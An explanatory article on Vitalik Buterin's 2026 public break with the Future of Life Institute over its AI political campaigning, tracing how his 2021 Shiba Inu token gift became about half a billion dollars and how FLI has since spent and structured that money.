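# Vitalik Buterin's break with the Future of Life Institute over AI politics

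## What Buterin said and how the institute answered

On 13 March 2026 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a long post on the social network X about the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. In 2021 he had given FLI a huge holding of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency, which FLI sold for about half a billion dollars. Buterin wrote that people should not read the gift as support for FLI's current political work on artificial intelligence. He warned that well-funded campaigns of this kind could provoke a backlash or solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president and chief executive, answered with a conciliatory statement, which the news site Cointelegraph added to its report on 16 March.

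The two men agree that advanced AI could do irreversible harm. They disagree about whether a very rich charity should put its effort into changing laws and public opinion, and about what sort of laws that effort would produce.

### The people and the terms

Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together. People use it to run programs and move money, and its currency is ether (ETH). Buterin is also known as an essayist. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, recommended him to Fortune's readers in that role shortly after Buterin published a long essay on techno-optimism.

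The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Soon afterwards, according to its *Finances* page, Elon Musk provided the first funding for a programme of academic grants in AI safety. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, FLI's press officer, Hardin (2026), wrote that it had more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and called it the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. FLI works on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the older examples. Most of FLI's public work is now about AI, and it is particularly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

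An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Some companies keep their models closed, meaning they hold the file on their own servers and sell access to it, so they can cut off a dangerous customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have made. Buterin wrote "open-source AI", a looser term that people commonly use for the same models.

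### The post of 13 March

EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces Buterin's opening lines, in which he explained that people on X often brought up his donation and connected him to "various policy actions" that FLI takes. He wanted to set the record straight on the nature of the connection and on "similarities and differences" between his views and FLI's. He did not name a particular action at that point, but FLI had recently taken some that he could have meant. In February it had launched an advertising campaign about AI with a budget of up to $8 million, and on 4 March, as Hardin announced, it had joined a coalition of unions, churches and political groups in issuing the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

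Buterin then explained where the money came from. The creators of SHIB had sent him a vast number of tokens, unasked, so that they could advertise him as a holder. He sold some for ether, gave about $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve, and split the rest between FLI and CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid relief fund. He thought FLI would raise $10 million to $25 million from its half. By his account, he believed he was making a large but ordinary donation, and the market turned it into half a billion dollars.

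Buterin also described the "comprehensive roadmap" that FLI had shown him and that he thought he was funding. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes the passage at length. He wrote that the roadmap covered the major existential risks, biological and nuclear as well as AI, and included "pro-peace" and "pro-epistemics" work. By "pro-epistemics" he meant helping people know the truth when others are trying to mislead them. None of the coverage reproduces the roadmap, so the charge that FLI has departed from it rests on Buterin's memory of a pitch from five years earlier.

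By Buterin's account, the departure was "an internal pivot" after which FLI took up "cultural and political action as a primary method", in the words of Malwa's (2026) report for the crypto news outlet CoinDesk, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*. Along with his complaint, Buterin gave FLI's reason, which was that AGI is advancing rapidly and somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. This is a serious argument, and he did not try to refute it. If the companies are going to spend heavily on politics anyway, a safety group that stays out leaves them unopposed without keeping money out of AI policy.

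Buterin answered that the remedy has dangers of its own. He worried that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" easily produces unintended results, provokes backlashes, and settles on solutions that are both authoritarian and fragile. That combination seems odd at first, because people who defend heavy-handed rules usually argue that such rules at least hold up.

Buterin's example was biosafety. He wrote that FLI's main approach has been to ask how to put guards into AI models and into biosynthesis devices, the machines that build strands of DNA to order, so that they refuse to make dangerous things. He considered this very fragile. A user can jailbreak a model, which means wording a request to get past its refusals, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further until the refusals are gone. He argued that this fragility leads to coercion, because anyone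 who relies wholly on refusals has to treat every model without them as a threat. Open-weight models come first, because their users can remove the guards, and so the next demand is "let's ban open-source AI". After that, any rival laboratory that might build an unguarded system is also a threat, and the demand becomes support for "one good-guy AI company" that establishes global dominance and lets nobody else catch up. Buterin wrote that plans like this "make the rest of the world your enemy".

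In the passage that Bitcoinist quotes, Buterin described what can happen if someone relies entirely on this one strategy. He did not write that FLI had asked for a ban on open models or had picked a company to win.

Buterin also objected that governments exempt their own national security organisations when they restrict a dangerous technology, and that those organisations are often a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. Even a rule that nobody could jailbreak would therefore not cover some of the actors it should. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), he also warned that AI safety could lose credibility around the world if people came to associate it with one company's or one country's bid to dominate the technology.

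Buterin contrasted this approach with his own programme, d/acc, which involves building defensive technology and giving it away so that the world can better withstand dangerous inventions without anyone having to control them. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he had recently put about $40 million into the programme, a large part of it for secure hardware.

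At the end of the post, Buterin said some of FLI's recent work had "heartened" him, above all the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which in his words "unites conservatives, progressives and libertarians, America, Europe and China". He also welcomed FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. He wrote that he had raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before, and he wished the organisation well and asked it to be careful.

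This praise makes his position harder to state than the headlines suggested, because the declaration is a piece of cultural and political action. A coalition drafted it in workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and released it with polling to show how popular its principles were. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both endorsed it. If Buterin objected to all political work, he should have objected to this. He seems to like that it starts from a principle very different people can accept and casts nobody as the enemy. The claim about China is generous, though, because the supporters Hardin listed are overwhelmingly American.

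### Where the coverage overstated

Several outlets made the break sound cleaner than it was. One version of the CoinDesk story circulated under a headline that ended "and Vitalik regrets it", and the summary in TodayOnChain's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI policy war chest* says he expressed regret. Malwa quoted no such expression in the version of the article headed "recounts". Buterin explained why he gave, how far the sum exceeded his guess and what troubles him about the recipient's later choices. He may privately wish he had kept the tokens from FLI, but that is a guess based on his post, and "regrets" presents it as something he said.

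"Withdraws support" is a worse description, because Buterin had no support to withdraw. He had completed his gift in 2021, and FLI describes it as unconditional. FLI also calls him its largest donor by far and says, consistent with his own account, that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The phrase appears in *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute* (2026), a story by the crypto news site Blockonomi that the exchange MEXC republished. Less than three hours earlier, MEXC had carried another Blockonomi story on the same post, in which Buterin only "distances himself" from FLI's strategy while defending the donation.

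The "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in CoinDesk's headline combines two sums, and only one of them, around $500 million, went to FLI. The other half went to CryptoRelief and paid for medical infrastructure in India and for Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. Malwa also wrote that FLI "is now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in ways that make Buterin uncomfortable. That is hard to reconcile with FLI's accounts, which show spending of $46.2 million in all of 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charities. PANews' *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026) made a larger error when it reported that FLI had "disbursed" about $500 million, which was roughly the amount FLI raised by selling the tokens.

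Smaller errors matter because so many people learned of the post second-hand. The second Blockonomi story describes FLI as having itself installed protective measures in AI models and laboratory equipment, but FLI is a think tank, and Buterin was criticising a policy it favours. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Buterin Explains $500M SHIB Gift, Pushes Back on AI Regulation Campaigns* (2026) puts two different wordings of his $10–25 million estimate in quotation marks, so readers cannot tell which he wrote.

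The more careful outlets used milder verbs. The Block said Buterin questioned a political pivot, judging by TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* opens with a fair one-sentence paraphrase of his position, that his earlier donation does not mean he agrees with the group's current political stance on AI.

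### Aguirre's reply

FLI did not immediately respond to CoinDesk's request for comment on the day of the post. In a statement that Cointelegraph later added, Aguirre expressed respect for Buterin and said that they shared a pro-human aim. He also said that FLI supports coordination, secure chips, compute governance and formal verification. Compute governance means rules about who may assemble and use the large amounts of computing power needed to train advanced AI. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or chip meets its specification.

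Some of this common ground is real, since much of Buterin's recent $40 million is going to secure hardware. But the same chip can protect its owner against intruders or enforce a regulator's limit on its owner, so two people can agree on the hardware and still disagree about its purpose. Compute governance fits his views less easily. Somebody, probably a government, has to decide who gets computing power, and a government that rations it will be tempted to exempt its own security agencies, which is the exemption Buterin complained about.

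Aguirre barely addressed the objections in his statement. He did not respond to the claims that FLI had abandoned the 2021 roadmap or that big political money tends to backfire. He did not defend safeguards against the charge that users can remove them, or say whether a policy built on safeguards must end in a ban on open models. He also did not mention the national security exemptions. He may have had innocent reasons, since a short comment to a news site is a poor place for a point-by-point rebuttal and FLI had little to gain from a public quarrel with its largest donor.

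Two of the gaps look smaller given what FLI had already published. "Avoiding Concentration of Power" is one of the five headings of its 4 March declaration, so FLI had already publicly opposed at least the outcome Buterin feared, a world under one dominant company. In the press release for the declaration, Aguirre had also called the pro-human movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley's race to replace humans. On that view, the public was already angry and the campaign expresses that anger, which partly answers the fear that politics manufactured with big money ends in a backlash. But it barely addresses which laws an angry movement would win, which was the larger part of Buterin's worry.

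His own view had not softened by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported on 5 December 2026 that he had written a new essay in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. The essay argued against "Plan C", under which a safety-minded company would gain a decisive lead, have its rivals halted worldwide and share the benefits later. A lone good-guy company had been the last step in the scenario he warned FLI about in March, and by December he was arguing against people who proposed it as a plan.

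## How the SHIB tokens became about half a billion dollars

In August 2020 an anonymous developer who went by Ryoshi created Shiba Inu in imitation of Dogecoin, an earlier joke currency with a dog as its logo. Ryoshi sent half the supply, about 500 trillion tokens, to Buterin. The other half went into Uniswap, an automated exchange that runs on Ethereum, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021).

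Ryoshi explained the choice in a mock white paper called the "woofpaper", quoted in Fortune's *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021). "There is no greatness without vulnerability," Ryoshi wrote, and Shiba would grow as long as Buterin did not "rug us", meaning sell out and leave everyone else with worthless tokens. The choice also made commercial sense, because people who buy a new token worry that its creators have kept a large share and will dump it on them. Buterin was famous and did not need the money, so his wallet looked like a safe place to put half the supply, and some holders came to believe the tokens would never leave it.

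Another project had used Buterin's wallet as advertising before Shiba's creators did. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2021, Buterin recalled that a project called Tellor had put about $50,000 of its tokens into his wallet around the end of 2020, and that its fans then announced on Twitter that he was a supporter. He sold the tokens publicly. Shiba's creators sent theirs to a wallet he could not easily reach, though he did not know whether they had planned this or were lucky.

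Reports differ on when Buterin received the tokens. CoinDesk wrote in May 2021 that he had received them in "recent weeks", and MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Details Disposal of 500 Trillion SHIB* (2026) gives the year as 2021 but also calls them part of the initial supply. McGregor and colleagues date Ryoshi's statement about the gift to August 2020, when the token launched, which is a more likely date for the gift. The tokens became a fortune only the next spring, when SHIB rose by nearly 900% in about two weeks and peaked at $0.00003791 on 10 May 2021. At that price, 500 trillion tokens had a book value (the number of tokens times the latest market price) of about $19 billion.

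### Recovering the key

Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a very long secret number, can spend what the wallet holds. Buterin had kept this wallet "cold", meaning he never let the key touch a computer connected to the internet. The laptop he used for it was in Canada. As a backup, he had written two numbers that added up to the key on separate sheets of paper. He carried one sheet and kept the other in Canada. If one of the two numbers is picked at random, a thief who finds only one sheet learns practically nothing about the key.

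Covid travel restrictions kept Buterin away from the laptop. Once he realised what the tokens might be worth, he bought a new computer, phoned his family, had them read out their number and added it to his own. According to Malwa, Buterin said in 2026 that his stepmother had gone into his closet for the paper and that the numbers had 78 digits. He had said 80 in 2021, but 78 is exact, because an Ethereum key is a 256-bit number and the largest of those has 78 decimal digits.

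The same wallet held 325,000 ether, worth more than $1 billion at that week's price. Before Buterin used the key on his everyday computer, he moved the ether to a multi-signature wallet, where several people must approve any payment. He told Fridman that he spent two days on this, checked some of the wallet's code himself, and worried that he would lose everything to a bug or a mistake.

### Where the tokens went

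Buterin then sold some of his meme tokens for ether. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Dumps Dogecoin Clone Tokens* (2021) reported the sales on 13 May and linked to the transactions on the public ledger. He sold Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars as well as SHIB, because the makers of those two coins had copied the SHIB stunt.

Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story* lists where much of the ether went: 13,292 to GiveWell, 1,000 to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on extending life, and 500 to CryptoRelief. McGregor and colleagues valued the 500 ether at $1.8 million, or $3,600 each. At that price, GiveWell received about $48 million, which supports Buterin's 2026 figure of $50 million. Stockhead, an Australian site, wrote $67 million, apparently in Australian dollars. People who followed the ledger at the time also counted about 1,050 ether going to the Machine Intelligence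 Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and 500 to the Charter Cities Institute.

He gave away far more in tokens than in ether. On 12 May he sent CryptoRelief just over 50 trillion SHIB and some other meme coins, together worth about $1.2 billion on paper. Late on 16 May he burned more than 410 trillion SHIB by sending them to an address from which nobody can spend them. He wrote in a note on the ledger that this was 90% of the SHIB left in his wallet. The other 10% would go to a "not yet decided" charity that, like CryptoRelief, worked to prevent large-scale loss of life but took a longer view. He added that he did not want to be "a locus of power of that kind" and would prefer coin makers to give to charities directly.

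That charity was almost certainly FLI. On the podcast in June, he said another group had received a batch of tokens but would not name it because he thought it wanted to make its own announcement. The gift attracted little notice until March 2024, when Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported it for Politico from a transparency filing that FLI had made in the European Union the year before. The quantities also fit. If 410 trillion was 90% of what remained, the last tenth was about 46 trillion tokens, with a book value of about $730 million at CoinDesk's price of roughly $0.000016. That is not far from the value FLI later put on the gift.

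Malwa's report of the 2026 account leaves out the burn, though MEXC's story includes it. The "halves" that went to CryptoRelief and FLI are halves of the roughly 96 trillion tokens Buterin gave away, about a fifth of what Ryoshi had sent him. In his introduction to the podcast episode, Fridman wrongly said that 90% was burned and 10% donated to India, conflating the tenth that went to CryptoRelief with the later tenth that Buterin held back. Buterin corrected this in the conversation, putting the donated share at 20%. The published figures for the gifts and the burn add up to slightly more than the full 500 trillion tokens because of rounding, so he can have sold only a small part of the SHIB himself.

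His later accounts also make the donation sound quicker than it was. In a March 2024 reply to Bordelon's article, quoted in AMBCrypto's *How Shiba Inu ‘outperformed’ Vitalik Buterin’s expectations* (2024), he said he had sent FLI's tokens quickly because he expected the price to fall a hundredfold within days. He did rush the sales and the CryptoRelief gift, but four days after that gift he had still not settled on the second charity, and by then SHIB had lost more than half of its peak price. The delay makes the donation more deliberate than "I quickly sent a pile" suggests. He may have used the time to study FLI's roadmap, which would fit his 2026 claim that he gave because of it.

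FLI was one of several recipients. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Buterin described the Shiba gifts as "a pretty broad spray" in which global public health received the largest share. He was right if the gifts are valued on the day he made them, since CryptoRelief and GiveWell together received well over $1 billion in tokens and ether.

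### Why a sale should have raised so little

Book value rests on the assumption that every token will fetch what the last one did. On Uniswap it is easy to work out how wrong that can be, because a seller there trades with a pool, a stock of tokens and a stock of money under the control of a program. Suppose the pool holds x tokens and y dollars. (SHIB's pool would have held ether in place of dollars, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged.) The program accepts any trade that keeps the product of the two stocks constant, so people call this a constant-product pool. A seller who adds Δx tokens raises the token stock to x + Δx. To keep the product at xy, the dollar stock has to fall to xy/(x + Δx), and the seller takes the difference:

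proceeds = y − xy/(x + Δx) = yΔx/(x + Δx)

This ignores a small trading fee. The quoted price before the sale is y/x, so the tokens' book value is yΔx/x, which is always more than the proceeds. However many tokens the seller sells, the proceeds stay below y, the amount of dollars in the pool.

If a pool has y = $20 million, someone who sells ten times as many tokens as it contains would receive $20 million × 10/11, or about $18.2 million, for tokens with a book value of $200 million. Other sales into the same pool would go as follows.

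| Tokens sold, as a multiple of the pool's tokens | Book value | Proceeds | Price afterwards, as a share of the starting price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $2 million | $1.8 million | 83% |
| 1 | $20 million | $10 million | 25% |
| 10 | $200 million | $18.2 million | 0.8% |
| 100 | $2 billion | $19.8 million | 0.01% |

The row for ten times the pool looks much like what Buterin said he expected for FLI, which was a price about a hundred times lower and $10 million to $25 million in cash. There is no evidence that he did this calculation, and the real pool may have been much larger or smaller than $20 million. But someone thinking mainly about Uniswap could easily have arrived at figures of roughly this size.

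Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that SHIB trading was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that CryptoRelief would probably raise much less than the headline sum. CryptoRelief promised only "a sizeable chunk" of that sum.

On the podcast in 2021, a few weeks after the donations, Buterin said he had had no idea whether the market would crash after he sold $1 million worth, or $10 million, or whether he might get as much as $200 million. The range of $10 million to $25 million comes from his 2024 post, and hindsight may have narrowed it. But nothing he said in 2021 suggests he expected a single charity to raise half a billion dollars.

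FLI had $2.4 million at the start of 2021, so even the low end of his range would have changed it. A donor who expects to make a charity five or ten times richer might reasonably leave the details to its board. But FLI became more than two hundred times richer, and if Buterin had foreseen that, he would have had much more reason to ask how it might use the money if its priorities changed.

### How the charities raised more

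McGregor and colleagues reported that SHIB fell by 33% after the gift to CryptoRelief, cutting the coin's total market value by nearly $4 billion to $7.6 billion. Akita Inu fell by 44% and Dogelon Mars by 57%. Ether dropped 10% within a day, so a slide across the whole crypto market probably caused part of the fall. Holders worried about what the fund might sell, and some of them attacked Buterin online. But SHIB fell far less than the 99% he had feared, and the burn on 16 May hardly moved the price.

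The pool formula describes a single sale into one pool while nobody else trades. By mid-May, SHIB was trading more widely, as two very large exchanges, Binance and Huobi, had just listed it. These exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices, many of them from customers who never use Uniswap. A big sale uses up the best offers and pushes the price down, but other customers then place new ones. Traders also buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, so a seller on one exchange indirectly draws on the money on all of them.

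Selling slowly can raise even more. Suppose the seller splits the same holding into 100 equal parts and, after each sale into the imaginary pool with $20 million, waits until new buyers have brought the pool back to where it started. Each part then yields $1.8 million and the whole holding about $182 million, ten times what a single sale would raise. This works only if buyers keep bringing in new money. However skilled FLI's and CryptoRelief's traders were, their proceeds came from people who wanted to buy a dog coin, many of them presumably small speculators.

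Buyers did keep turning up. The coin's official Twitter account welcomed the CryptoRelief gift as a source of "invaluable legitimacy", so the donation advertised the token much as Ryoshi had hoped Buterin's ownership would. Buterin also burned most of his holding, which removed the largest stock of tokens that anyone might have dumped later. SHIB reached a new record price in October 2021. The following month, one early holder moved $2.78 billion worth between wallets in a day, according to a blockchain analyst quoted in Fortune (2021). That figure is also a book value, since the holder moved the tokens rather than selling them, but it gives an idea of how large the market had become.

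CryptoRelief said that professionals were working to get the best price, and one of its members wrote that the group was looking for ways to use the money without harming small investors in SHIB. By June Buterin had talked to some of the charities and was impressed by how much they had raised. He thought he could have done better with his own sales if he had spoken to traders first.

FLI's sales are harder to trace, because neither its accounts nor the press coverage names the traders, exchanges or dates. FLI's revenue for 2021 was $549.5 million. If nearly all of that came from 46 trillion tokens, the average price was about $0.000012. The record price in October was higher than the May peak of $0.00003791, so selling them all near that price would have brought in well over $1 billion. FLI probably sold most of its SHIB at other times, and for less than the price on the day of the gift.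 It had certainly finished by the end of 2022, when it had passed most of the money to other organisations and its financial statements put its total assets at $11.8 million.

### Reconciling the figures for FLI's share

The highest figure, $665.8 million, is a valuation of the tokens. FLI's spokesman, Ben Cumming, gave Bordelon that figure, and FLI put the gift at €603 million in the EU filing. The two figures imply about $1.10 to the euro, close to the exchange rate in 2023, when FLI made the filing, and well below the rate in May 2021. FLI therefore probably valued the tokens once, in dollars, and converted the figure later.

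The $549.5 million is the total revenue on FLI's 2021 tax return, according to both InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* and Intellispect. An American charity that receives property normally records it at its market value that day. If the charity later sells the property for less, it subtracts the loss from its revenue. Selling the tokens for around 17% less than they were worth when FLI received them would produce the gap of about $116 million. The totals do not prove this happened, but they are consistent with a charity selling a large holding in a falling market. They are also consistent with one another, since FLI began the year with $2.4 million, spent $16.1 million and finished with assets of $537.1 million, within about $1 million of what its revenue would imply.

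Buterin's figure of about $500 million seems to be a round number for the cash FLI raised. He did not run the sales, so the tax return is the better source, but "about half a billion dollars" fits both figures.

The "$1 billion" in CoinDesk's headline includes both CryptoRelief's proceeds and FLI's. In 2021, newspapers gave nearly the same figure for the book value of CryptoRelief's tokens before the fund had sold them. Malwa also wrote that Buterin's original holding reached a book value of "over $1 billion", which is true but far too low, since the tokens he burned alone had a book value of $6.7 billion.

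## Who controls the money and what it has paid for

When Buterin gave FLI the tokens, he gave up any say in how it would use them. FLI is a 501(c)(3), the US tax status of a charity, and an unconditional gift to a charity transfers ownership completely. The charity's directors decide how to spend the money, within its stated purposes and tax law, which allows some lobbying but forbids supporting or opposing candidates. The donor can complain or stop giving, but cannot take the money back.

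A donor who wants more control has to arrange it beforehand, for instance by restricting the gift to pandemic research or by paying in yearly instalments. Charities account for restricted money separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 define funds "without donor restrictions" as those that management and the board may spend on the organisation's main objectives at their discretion. According to Intellispect, FLI put all of its net assets in that class at the end of 2021. The roadmap that Buterin remembers may have persuaded him to give, but it did not limit how FLI could use the gift. FLI's directors do not have to act on his public criticism.

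### The five directors

FLI has five directors. Max Tegmark, a physicist, is president, and Aguirre runs the organisation day to day. The others are Meia Chita-Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows the same five names on FLI's tax return for 2014, when it spent $22,410. In 2020 FLI still spent under $500,000 and paid no salaries. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes the organisation before the gift as "small and largely volunteer-run". By 2024 it had 29 employees and the same people in charge.

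FLI's 2024 tax return lists only two of the five directors as independent, according to figures republished by Siviq, a charity-data site. Broadly, directors count as independent if neither they nor their relatives earn significant money from the charity or its related organisations. Aguirre earned $513,622 from FLI in 2024, including benefits, and Tegmark earned $457,840 from a related organisation. FLI also disclosed that its president and treasurer have a family relationship. A subcommittee of independent directors sets pay, and the board reported no conflicts of interest that year. Hardly anyone from outside the founding group has a vote on how FLI uses a very large gift. None of this is improper, and small charities often have boards made up of founders.

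Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions. But Tallinn, another donor, votes as a director under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, according to FLI's finances page. FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build AGI, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. This protects it from the companies it wants regulated. A charity with an endowment, a fund it invests and draws on over time, can also keep such a rule more easily.

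### Where the half billion went

FLI lost a large part of the gift's value to falling prices. ProPublica's figures for 2021 include a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales, presumably because FLI sold the tokens for less than they were worth when they arrived. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show another loss of $150.8 million on investments in 2022, a bad year for both shares and cryptocurrencies. The two losses total about $274 million, or two-fifths of the value at which FLI first recorded the tokens.

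FLI gave away most of what remained. It made $372.7 million in grants in 2022, while its own programmes and management cost only $6.3 million. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million in twelve months, and then to $1.2 million at the end of 2023. Much of the money went to new organisations that FLI's own directors controlled, so the fall in net assets does not mean that FLI had spent all of Buterin's gift on outside causes.

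The largest known recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, which FLI established in Nevada in 2022. *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on the grant-seekers' site Kindora, lists an FLI grant of $162,587,667 to establish it. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but Lightcone's 2022 return, republished by Siviq, shows the same sum arriving from related organisations. Lightcone had no staff and four directors, Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. It finished 2022 with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and private companies, and classed all of it as restricted by the donor. FLI therefore seems to have attached terms to its gift to Lightcone, which Buterin had not done with his gift to FLI.

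FLI also gave $25.0 million to the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), another new charity, which develops and supports institutions working on the same risks. FLF spent nothing in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*.

Lightcone gave $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. The charity that runs such a fund legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice about where to send it. FLI had given the same foundation $10 million in 2021 for a nearly identical purpose, and Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists two later grants from Lightcone totaling $10.75 million. Charities that run these funds publish their grants but do not usually disclose which fund each grant came from, so outsiders cannot trace this roughly $31 million to its final recipients.

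FLI's 2022 grants to Lightcone and FLF total $187.6 million, about half of what it gave away that year. Kindora lists some smaller grants from around the same time, but even if FLI made all of them in 2022, about $172 million has no identified recipient. Kindora lists only American recipients, and US charities report foreign grants by region, without naming the recipients. Lightcone's return mentions a related grant-making body in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, which could have received the money, but this is a guess that the published figures neither confirm nor rule out.

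These charities may be linked this way for a legal reason. American law treats a charity funded mainly by one donor as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another category, and private foundations pay a heavy tax on money they spend on lobbying. FLI and Lightcone avoid that status by being "supporting organizations" of FLF, which means they formally exist to further FLF's mission and share control with it. In its 2024 tax return, FLI therefore describes itself as supporting a foundation that it created and funded. The arrangement is lawful and lets FLI lobby like an ordinary charity, but it makes the money much harder for outsiders to follow.

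### What FLI spent in 2025

In 2025 FLI received $45.2 million from Lightcone. The auditors noted that one donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue, which from the figures must have been Lightcone. All other donors gave about $37,000 in total. Almost all of FLI's funding that year came from its own endowment, held by another charity, although its finances page says it "continually seeks to diversify its funding base".

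FLI keeps little money itself. Its net assets were $5.1 million at the end of 2024 and $4.3 million a year later, the latter enough for about five weeks of spending at the 2025 rate. Lightcone could therefore stop most of FLI's work by withholding its next grant. That power gives outsiders no extra check on FLI, because Lightcone's four directors in 2022 were also a majority of FLI's board.

FLI spent more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2024. The table compares the 2025 budget with those of the two previous years, which come from FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024.

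| Spending, in millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants to charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 58% |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 13% |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 11% |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 9% |
| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4% |
| Travel and events | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1% |
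| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 | 100% |

FLI's spending on marketing and communications grew sixfold in two years, which supports Buterin's impression that it has put more effort into reaching the public. But grants accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in total spending between 2024 and 2025. These accounts don't cover FLI's February 2026 advertising campaign, which had a budget of up to $8 million and could alone exceed all of its 2025 marketing spending.

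Kindora appears to put Lightcone's total assets at $174.4 million at the end of 2024, more than it held two years earlier, even after making $46.0 million in grants over that period. Lightcone's 2025 grant to FLI took about a quarter of those assets. An endowment meant to last forever usually pays out around 5% a year. If Lightcone has no other large source of income, it is spending its capital, and at the 2025 rate the remaining $129 million or so would last about three years, not counting investment returns. That would make sense for people who think AGI is close and see little point in saving money for decades from now.

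### Who received the grants

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight grants without giving amounts and refers readers elsewhere for the many grants the institute made through open calls for proposals. Two of the eight provided general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and to CARMA, which researches the risks of advanced AI and promotes that research. A third went to the Foresight Institute for a programme on hopeful visions of the future. The other five paid for a journalism project called "Unmasking AI", a faith-based initiative in Utah, online content by the film and television company HITRECORD, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project and a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy.

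Most of these projects aim at least partly to change policy or public opinion, so FLI's grant money may not all have gone to laboratories and universities. The stated goals of "Unmasking AI" are to raise public awareness and influence regulation, though FLI has no editorial control over its reporting. FLI has not given amounts for these projects, so readers cannot work out how much of the money paid for advocacy.

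FLI's 2024 return shows that it gave $2.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including Encode, which campaigns on AI policy; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and research on nuclear war. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.5 million, the Federation of American Scientists $750,000 for work on AI and global risk, and another fund $620,000 for university research on nuclear war. FLI's highest-paid contractor that year was Mithril Security, a French company that received $1.45 million for research on securing computing hardware, similar to work Buterin now funds himself. The second-highest was Bryson Gillette, a Washington communications firm, which received $1.12 million.

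FLI has also kept funding work much like the "pro-epistemics" work that Buterin remembers from the roadmap. The Improve the News Foundation, a related charity that offers free access to what it regards as unbiased news, received $16.3 million from FLI and Lightcone between 2021 and 2024. FLI also continued to make grants for work on nuclear risk, so it did not abandon the older programme when it took up AI politics. But Buterin objected to FLI's *primary* method, which cannot be determined from grants alone because staff time and public attention matter too.

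### Lobbying and the "war chest"

On its tax returns, FLI reported spending $89,004 on lobbying in 2021, $293,683 in 2022, $377,752 in 2023 and $401,201 in 2024. The total, $1.16 million, is about 0.2% of its revenue in the year of the gift and far less than the phrase "AI policy war chest" suggests. The Improve the News Foundation received fourteen times the lobbying total over the same period.

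These numbers are small partly because tax law defines lobbying narrowly. Direct lobbying means giving lawmakers or their staff a view on particular legislation, and grassroots lobbying means urging the public to do so. An advertisement warning that AI could replace workers counts as lobbying only if it refers to a particular bill and asks viewers to act on it. FLI can therefore spend millions on changing public opinion, as it did in 2025, and correctly report little or no grassroots lobbying. It classified all the lobbying it declared for 2024 as direct.

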